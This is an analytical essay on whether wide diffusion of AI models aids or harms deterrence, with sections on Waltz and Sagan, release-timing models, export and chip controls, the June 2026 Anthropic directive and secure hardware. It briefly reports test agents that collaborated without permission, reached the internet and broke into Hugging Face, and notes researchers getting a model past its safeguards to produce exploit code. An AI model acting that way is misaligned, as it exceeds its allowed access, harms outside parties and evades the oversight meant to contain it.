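The best-known argument that the spread of a dangerous capability can make war less likely is Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Waltz distinguished defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which makes the attacker suffer for it, and argued that nuclear weapons deter. A state that is close to winning something important from a nuclear power invites retaliation, so it can safely pursue only small gains, which are rarely worth a war.

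Leaders also take more care when a mistake could be disastrous. Waltz contrasted the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis with the Crimean War of the 1850s, which Britain and France blundered into expecting an easy victory. And a state with a nuclear deterrent doesn't need extra territory as a buffer, which removes one common reason for fighting.

If AI worked the same way, states might be cautious in a world with many copies. But Waltz thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons were spreading slowly, because rapid changes can be unsettling. Only seven countries, counting India and Israel, acquired them in the first 35 years of the nuclear age. By contrast, open-weight models now match the general performance of leading closed ones within months.

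Unlike nuclear missiles, AI models may also lose their value when a rival builds better ones. A better American missile did not make Soviet missiles useless, because missiles don't have to fight each other. Waltz contrasted them with the battleships that the *Dreadnought* made obsolete. In cyber conflict, AI models are closer to battleships. A newer model may repair the flaws that an older one could exploit, so a state that relies on copying has to keep copying newer models.

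It is also harder to frighten a rival with a model than with a nuclear weapon. A government can test a nuclear weapon openly, but if it shows what its model can do to a rival's networks, the rival will repair them.

Allies can pool compute much more easily than nuclear forces, which is one point in favour of AI diffusion. Waltz argued that allies gain little by combining their nuclear forces, partly because no country will let another make a decision that might be suicidal. Two weaker powers that hold the same AI model can divide the work between their data centres, which makes it easier for them to balance a stronger power.

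Waltz and Scott Sagan debated the issue in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book with the same title. Waltz held that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse". *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), an article on Arms Control Wonk, says Sagan expects more holders to make disaster more likely, through accident, miscalculation or the biases of the organisations in charge. It adds that the contest is unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

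The number of holders matters to Sagan because each one adds to the risk of an accident. If each holder had a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 10 percent with two holders and about 39 percent with ten. Waltz could reply that this calculation leaves out how each new deterrent makes deliberate war less likely. Nobody has good estimates of either the accident risk or the reduction in the risk of war.

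AI has already produced an accident of the kind Sagan has in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, the company's investigation found that its agents had collaborated without permission, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a military cyber unit's agents had broken into a foreign ministry in this way, the ministry might well have taken it for a deliberate attack.

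### Holders with no territory to threaten

A state can deter only someone it can identify and hurt. Nuclear weapons have so far stayed with governments, which have capitals and populations to lose, but groups that control no territory can also use a published model. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will leave nuclear deterrence between states largely intact, and he expects the worst security effects to come from such groups. He fears that advanced AI will give individuals and small groups access to weapons that can kill very large numbers of people.

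Fearon is slightly less worried about states. A government may want chemical or biological weapons, but it also has to fear retaliation and find a way to keep its own people from getting sick. He thinks it obvious that if AI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. One important obstacle he notes is that large quantities of an agent are hard to make and deliver, and easier to detect, so the greatest danger would come from one that spreads by itself.

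Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think a similar group with a capable AI adviser could do far worse, and reported in 2025 that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Passing a test is much easier than growing and releasing a virus, so the scores alone don't show how close a small group could get to doing that.

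Having many holders is a problem even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose one holder in a million would use a model for mass killing if it could. The chance that at least one holder would do so is about 1 in 100,000 with ten holders and 63 percent with a million. Governments are not a random sample of people, and some have killed on an enormous scale, but other governments at least know where they are.

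Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its limit in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main thought experiment, nuclear physics turns out differently and anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would do it, and no threat of retaliation would stop all of them.

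Bostrom hypothesised that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless preventive policing and global governance became much better. He did not show that AI, or any other technology, is that dangerous. But the remedy he considered, a government able to watch every laboratory and computer, would be very hard for its citizens or neighbouring states to resist. If widely held copies of AI led to even one catastrophe, frightened publics might accept such a government, and the spread of AI would end up concentrating power.

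Wide diffusion also makes it easier for states to hide their role in an attack. If only three governments have a model capable of a certain cyberattack and one of them is the victim, the other two are the only suspects. Once the weights are public, either could carry out the attack and blame criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, which could tempt a state to try one and make a crisis between great powers more likely.

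Easy copying might also harm the institutions that do the checking. Fearon expects AI to help small groups run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together. Madison's militias mattered because thirteen trusted state governments could direct them. A campaign that destroyed this kind of trust would weaken a check on power without changing the number of people or weapons on either side.

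Zuckerberg argues that institutions with more compute can hold back those with less. This is plausible for fraud and ordinary hacking, where a bank can block most attempts and recover from the rest. The argument is much weaker for a pathogen, because the attackers need to succeed only once. Even a government with a thousand times the attackers' computing power would still have to make and administer a vaccine.

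The defender also can't rely on cost to keep small groups out. Commey reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimates for a simulated cyberattack in which a model used 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, this would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude skilled operators and access to a real target, which cost far more.

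### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Both cases depend on what happens if a developer keeps its weights private. Commey models this decision with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or find another one. Defenders, such as software maintainers and small organisations, have fewer ways to get one. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not put much effort into getting it.

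For each of the first two groups, Commey assumes a constant rate, λ, at which it obtains an adequate substitute for the withheld model. The chance of having one within t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. An adversary with a rate of 0.30 a year for theft, 0.40 for distillation and 0.25 for foreign releases, to take invented figures, has a total rate of 0.95. That total is the one Commey uses for adversaries, and he uses 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the formula gives these results:

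| Group | Assumed rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute within a year | Gains access only through release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | No limit | About 0% | About 100% |

So withholding the model would delay more of the defenders than of the adversaries it was meant to stop. But opportunists gain the most from release because they have no other way to get the capability. The table can therefore support either releasing the model or withholding it, depending on how much harm opportunists would do.

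Commey assumed these rates for illustration and did not measure them. In another set he gives, with a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. The model might also be more useful for attack than for defence. At his main rates, release would give adversaries the larger gain in capability over a year only if the model were at least 28 percent more useful to them than to defenders.

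Commey writes about the welfare of society, but his reasoning also applies to the balance of power. A weaker state without a major intelligence service is in much the same position as his defenders. If an American company withholds a model, China may steal it or build its own, while Brazil or Indonesia waits. Secrecy then protects the American lead over countries that pose no threat to it, but is less effective against China, the main rival.

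The argument is strongest if the rival already has an equivalent model. Withholding then takes nothing from the rival but still deprives others of a way to protect themselves. Commey concludes that withholding is worthwhile in this case only if the misuse and rare disasters it prevents outweigh the protection that defenders lose.

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in illustrates the loss. Its staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. They first tried commercial models through the developers' online services, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They finished the job on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The episode shows the value of a copy the defender controls, but not that everyone needs one, since a developer could instead approve trusted investigators in advance.

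A developer can also give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later. For this to help, the defenders must put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. If they do so at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey assumes that defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes nearly five months on average. At that rate, a six-month head start succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and a full year raises this only to 70 percent. In a less favourable example, where deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Most of the benefit comes from defenders acting quickly, and a long head start does little for slow ones.

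Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, permanent restriction in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These figures are shares of the combinations he tested, not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges of his assumptions and in 32.3 percent when he widened them.

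Permanent restriction was best in only 2.5 percent of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse, compared with 38.2 percent of those with the most. Safeguards on published weights did well partly because they can discourage casual users, even though experts can remove them. The results show that no single policy is best whatever the facts, but they don't support publishing any particular model.

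### Attack and defence at different scales

Even if everyone receives the same AI model, one side may benefit more from it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that when both sides increase their investment, this favours attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

At first, more investment by both sides helps the attacker find and exploit gaps in the defender's coverage. Beyond some point, few gaps remain. A wall along half a border does little good because an army can go round it, but a wall twice as long may close the border completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border.

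Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good models. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
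| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Diffusion seems to help attackers as the models improve from 1 percent to 50 percent, then helps the defender as they improve from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. An attacker who needs only one flaw keeps a good chance of success until the defender's search is almost perfect, so the dangerous period might be long. To publish a model at the safest moment, a state would have to know where its networks were on this curve.

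The table also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Hendrycks and colleagues object that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because the systems have to run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business. They consider frequently updated programs, such as Chrome, much easier to protect. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that reports flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired them.

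Defence may never catch up in some fields. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it might eventually do so against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think attack has the advantage in biology, because a pathogen multiplies while scientists are still working on a cure. They would therefore let technologies that favour defence spread widely, and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to restrict technologies that favour attack but do only local harm.

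However, diffusion that gradually shifted the advantage to defenders could make relations between states worse before it made them better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states fare best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily to deter each other and their wars are large when deterrence fails. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

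### A few states or everyone

Much of the case for diffusion is about states, while much of the case against it is about non-state actors. If the United States, China and one or two others had similar models, none would have a monopoly, and each would know whom to hold responsible. Also publishing the weights would help these states little, since they can usually get a substitute, but it would help opportunists a great deal.

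Hendrycks and colleagues come close to recommending that capable AI spread among states but not beyond them. They think publishing model weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They would have the superpowers compete over chips and drones instead of each seeking a monopoly on capable AI. They also propose an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists, in the spirit of the Biological Weapons Convention.

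Fearon also thinks the leading AI states may share an interest in stopping the spread of dangerous biology and chemistry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But he expects agreement to be much harder, because wide access to biological research brings enormous benefits and inspectors would struggle to spot the forbidden work.

A small club would also leave out the countries with the strongest claim to a copy. A weaker state that cannot steal a model gets nothing from a balance among the great powers unless one of them chooses to protect it. Admitting more states would help, but each new member is another place from which the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did. If each member independently had a 5 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 14 percent with three members and 40 percent with ten.

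No single government can decide how far capability spreads. Commey points out that American chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and that Beijing cannot recall copies held abroad. Both governments also encourage open-weight or open-source AI in their official plans. A state that withholds its own models is still affected by the models others publish.

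The two sides therefore disagree about several things that evidence could settle:

- **How long each group has to wait for a substitute.** The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea, but it doesn't show when a particular state or criminal group could actually use one. If weaker states wait years while strong rivals wait weeks, secrecy is hard to defend.
- **How much a model adds in the physical world.** Trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work, with and without AI help, would be more informative than tests of knowledge. A large effect would strengthen the case for restriction even if it did nothing to slow rival states.
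- **How fast defenders turn a model into protection.** The useful figure is the time from finding a flaw to repairing it on most machines. If this takes days, wide access to models helps defenders, but if it takes years, attackers gain more.
- **Whether victims can trace an attack.** Good tracing would let states go on deterring one another even when everyone had the same model. It would do less against people who don't mind being caught.

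Whether easy copying helps or hurts mutual checking may depend on the ability being copied. The case for letting an ability spread is fairly good for finding software flaws, wherever operators can repair their systems quickly. It is poor for designing pathogens, because a few more states with that ability would do little to restrain the others, while one more group with it might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers can't easily publish a general model with only the safer abilities, since anyone with the weights can retrain it or remove its safeguards.

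## Can a state tie AI capability to its own territory?

Companies hold most frontier model weights, so a government that wants to keep them in the country has to use its legal power over the firms, staff and data centres there. The United States has used this power to restrict exports of chips and weights and, in June 2026, to stop a company from giving foreigners access to two of its models.

These laws bind companies that have something to lose in the country, but they do little to stop a spy who is already breaking more serious laws. They also control people less firmly than files, as Britain found when Samuel Slater took its textile methods to America. A country can also attract fewer skilled people from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by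 89 percent since 2017.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 96 days to reach that threshold. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to American technology, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import.

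A fixed threshold of this kind covers less over time. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth of the computing, well below the threshold. The rule would still cover the newest models, but not the level of ability it was meant to cover.

The weights control never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, effective from 19 November 2026, formally repealed the earlier one, including its control on weights. The United States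 therefore no longer has a standing export control written specifically for model weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, compare such controls with American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those restrictions failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. The comparison fits algorithmic insights and published models well, but closed weights less well. Nobody can reconstruct a secret file of 2.8 trillion numbers from a journal article, so a control on closed weights can work until a copy leaks.

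### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that must be made and shipped. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale, and Chinese companies could lawfully avoid them by renting the use of American chips in a third country's data centre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

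The November 2026 rule reverses much of that advice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, or with parents there. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or enough for 24 copies of Kimi K3 on installations like Hyperstack's. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

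The rule can also cover chips already abroad. A foreign data centre that later starts selling this much computing to a Chinese company needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if it won't tell them, BIS will presume the exporters knew about the forbidden use.

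The rule's legal footing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one.

These chip controls tie computing power more to American law than to American territory, since the chips may be in Malaysia. The controls also depend on other countries' territory. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and on advanced lithography (printing circuits onto chips), in which the Dutch company ASML leads the world. And the new rule does not stop a Chinese agency from running a stolen model on chips it already has at home.

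### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Most customers use frontier models through hosted access. The developer keeps the weights on servers that it or a cloud company runs, and customers send requests over the internet. A customer who is cut off cannot keep running the model because they have no copy of the weights.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their findings reached the government.

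Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained the text, and *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The order also applied inside the company, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's headquarters, for example, could no longer use the models.

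Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

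Anthropic and the administration gave different reasons for the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

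When Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems, several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is correct, the order took a defensive tool away from allied governments and companies while a Chinese model with the same ability remained in use. But the government may have feared that someone would soon find a broader bypass that exposed abilities Mythos has and Kimi lacks.

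The order also stretched the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. Fable's users receive answers to their questions without seeing the weights or the code. The government could reply that a user who asks enough questions can distil the model, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay casts doubt on this by pointing to finished programs, which the regulations exclude from the definition of a deemed export even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to something like source code. Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23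 June.

### How access returned, and the rules now

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos at first returned only for a set of American organisations.

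More or less in return, Anthropic added a filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and to set aside staff and computing power for joint work. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. No statute required Anthropic to get that approval before the release.

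Anthropic no longer needs an export licence to offer either model abroad. But the law that Lutnick used has not changed, and Commerce could send another company a similar letter at any time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed Commerce's June order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing new models' cyberattack capabilities, which might eventually make such decisions more predictable.

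Hosted access is the closest a state can come to turning AI into territorial power. The weights stay in place, foreigners can use the model only on the owner's terms, and the owner can withdraw access within hours. But the foreigners a government can cut off are mostly its allies and customers, who then have a reason to find another supplier.

### What a state without a frontier developer can secure

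Woodward and Rogoyski think such a state cannot realistically respond to this dependence by training frontier models of its own. They cite estimates that a single model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train by late 2027, on top of the data centres, and a state that paid for one would have to pay more for the next. It would also need experienced researchers, and few countries could hire enough of them. All 50 of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China.

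They propose instead securing the ability to run models and keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and they give rough costs for the parts.

| What the state secures | What this involves | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | Laws and institutions that govern the data used and let officials audit AI systems | Modest |
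| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | People who can judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The first figure is plausible given the cost of running Kimi K3. At Hyperstack's rental price of about $560,000 a year per installation, $50 million would pay for nearly 90 installations for a year. A government that built its own data centre would have different costs, but a medium-sized country could clearly afford $50 million.

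Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the government should store the weights itself, because a website that offers them for download can close just as a hosted service can. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 technology founders and companies wrote to the administration arguing for continued access. The Chinese government might also stop its companies from publishing future models. Neither decision would affect the copies already on a country's own servers, but those copies would become outdated.

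Britain has strong researchers and a respected institute for testing AI, but its leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the country's remaining exposure is mainly a matter for diplomacy. They want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance warning and exemptions for allies.

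They consider the objection that open-weight models make the worry unnecessary, and answer that controls can do harm for months or years before they fail. They also admit that June 2026 may have been an aberration, but expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. The history of satellite navigation supports them. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

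An open-weight reserve would keep a tax office running through another withdrawal like the one in June. It would help a cyber defence agency much less against attackers with the best closed models, given how far Kimi K3 trailed those models on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski call this kind of capability "a floor, not parity". For mutual checking, this means a weak state can keep functioning when a stronger one cuts it off, but gains little power to resist in the fields where the newest model matters most.

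### Permanent access without a copy

A state that receives weights can pass them on or remove their safeguards, while one that relies on hosted access can lose it overnight. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that would avoid both problems. Each AI chip would sit with its memory in a sealed enclosure, together with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. To share a model with another state, the developer would proceed roughly as follows:

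1. The developer encrypts the weights so that only particular chips, which the other state owns and keeps on its own soil, can decrypt them.
2. The second processor decrypts the weights inside the enclosure and lets the model run only with the agreed safeguards in place.
3. The other state sends in questions and gets answers, which the developer cannot read.
4. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It might also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

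Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could calm its rivals by giving them "irrevocable private black box access" to its model. The leader could still be confident that they could not modify the model or spread it further. Giving them this access would make the leader's promise to share believable, as giving them the weights would.

Whether access would be permanent depends on the rules in the second processor. Petrie and colleagues expect these devices to need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and to stop working without them. Whoever issued the updates could switch off the other state's model by withholding one. To prevent this, the states would have to let the owner of the chips approve updates, share that power among several governments, or exempt the agreed use from the update requirement.

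The chips would also not stop distillation, and the developer could not detect it from the pattern of questions because the receiving state's questions are private. Capping the output rate would slow distillation but would also limit honest use.

The technology is not ready. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but said that several technical problems remained and that early versions might have to compromise on security. Chips on the market at the time could encrypt a model's data while it ran on a single processor, but not across the many processors a frontier model needs. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that commercial chipmakers still did not design their products to resist physical attack. This gap is serious because the receiving state would have the chips in its own laboratories for years and could ruin hundreds of them while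 learning how to open one. Both sides would also have to trust the factory, so the design would have to be public and inspectors would have to watch the supply chain.

### What secrecy costs at home

Measures that keep foreign spies away from a model also keep out journalists, independent researchers, most legislators and most of the developer's own staff. If the government then controls who may use the model, a few officials could have a powerful tool that nobody else in the country can match or examine. In a joint statement in July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The warning is correct, though many of the signatories profit from open models.

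Madison's argument depended on citizens and state governments seeing a federal build-up in time to resist it. They would see little of a build-up inside a laboratory that has no customers and runs on an isolated network. Soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI agents could do much of the work of surveillance or policing, a government would need far fewer people to cooperate. By the rough estimate given earlier, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 agents.

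Tight security also reduces the number of people who could report abuse. Suppose each employee who understands how a government is using a model has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a serious abuse. With 1,000 such employees, somebody would almost certainly report it, but with 20 the chance is only about 18 percent. The same arithmetic applies to people who might sell the weights, which is why security specialists want small numbers.

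The June directive is a mild example of central control, because the government used it to withdraw a model rather than to turn one against anybody. One department acted through an unpublished letter, without formal review by the others. Even so, the press had the story that day, a lawsuit followed within two weeks, and the controls ended after 18 days. This happened largely because the models had many customers, who noticed the withdrawal. No customers would notice a secret order about a model in a sealed facility.

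The usual reply is that weak security gives the model to foreign intelligence services rather than to the public, and those services have no more reason than the home government to let courts or journalists examine it. A citizen who worries about surveillance gains nothing when a second government can run the model, and that government may use it against her too. Poor security is therefore a bad substitute for domestic checks. A leak that reached everyone would give the public the model, but it would also arm the small groups that no government can deter.

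This reply is correct but incomplete, because a citizen's own government can do more to her than a foreign one can. A foreign intelligence service can read her messages or disrupt her bank, but usually only her own government can arrest her, tax her or cancel an election she was going to vote in. Stopping foreign theft therefore does not make domestic control of the model safe, and the case for strong security is much better in a country whose courts and legislature can still restrain the government.

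A state can also protect a model's weights while disclosing other information about the model. A thief needs the weights or the training methods, and gains much less from knowing that the model exists, what it scored on tests of dangerous abilities, which agencies use it and under what rules. A government could publish most of that and let cleared inspectors from the legislature and the courts see the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish their criteria for restricting models and to require reports of serious incidents. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a transparent process set out in law.

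Some details would have to stay secret, such as the flaws a model has found in a rival's networks. Inspectors would rarely need to handle the weights. Ten inspectors who could read the records of what a model was asked to do, but could not copy the model, would add little to the risk of theft. They would also raise the number of people able to report an abuse from 20 to 30, which in the example above would raise the chance of a report from 18 to 26 percent. Inspectors whose job is to look for abuse would presumably raise that chance further, provided that the government could not choose or dismiss them.
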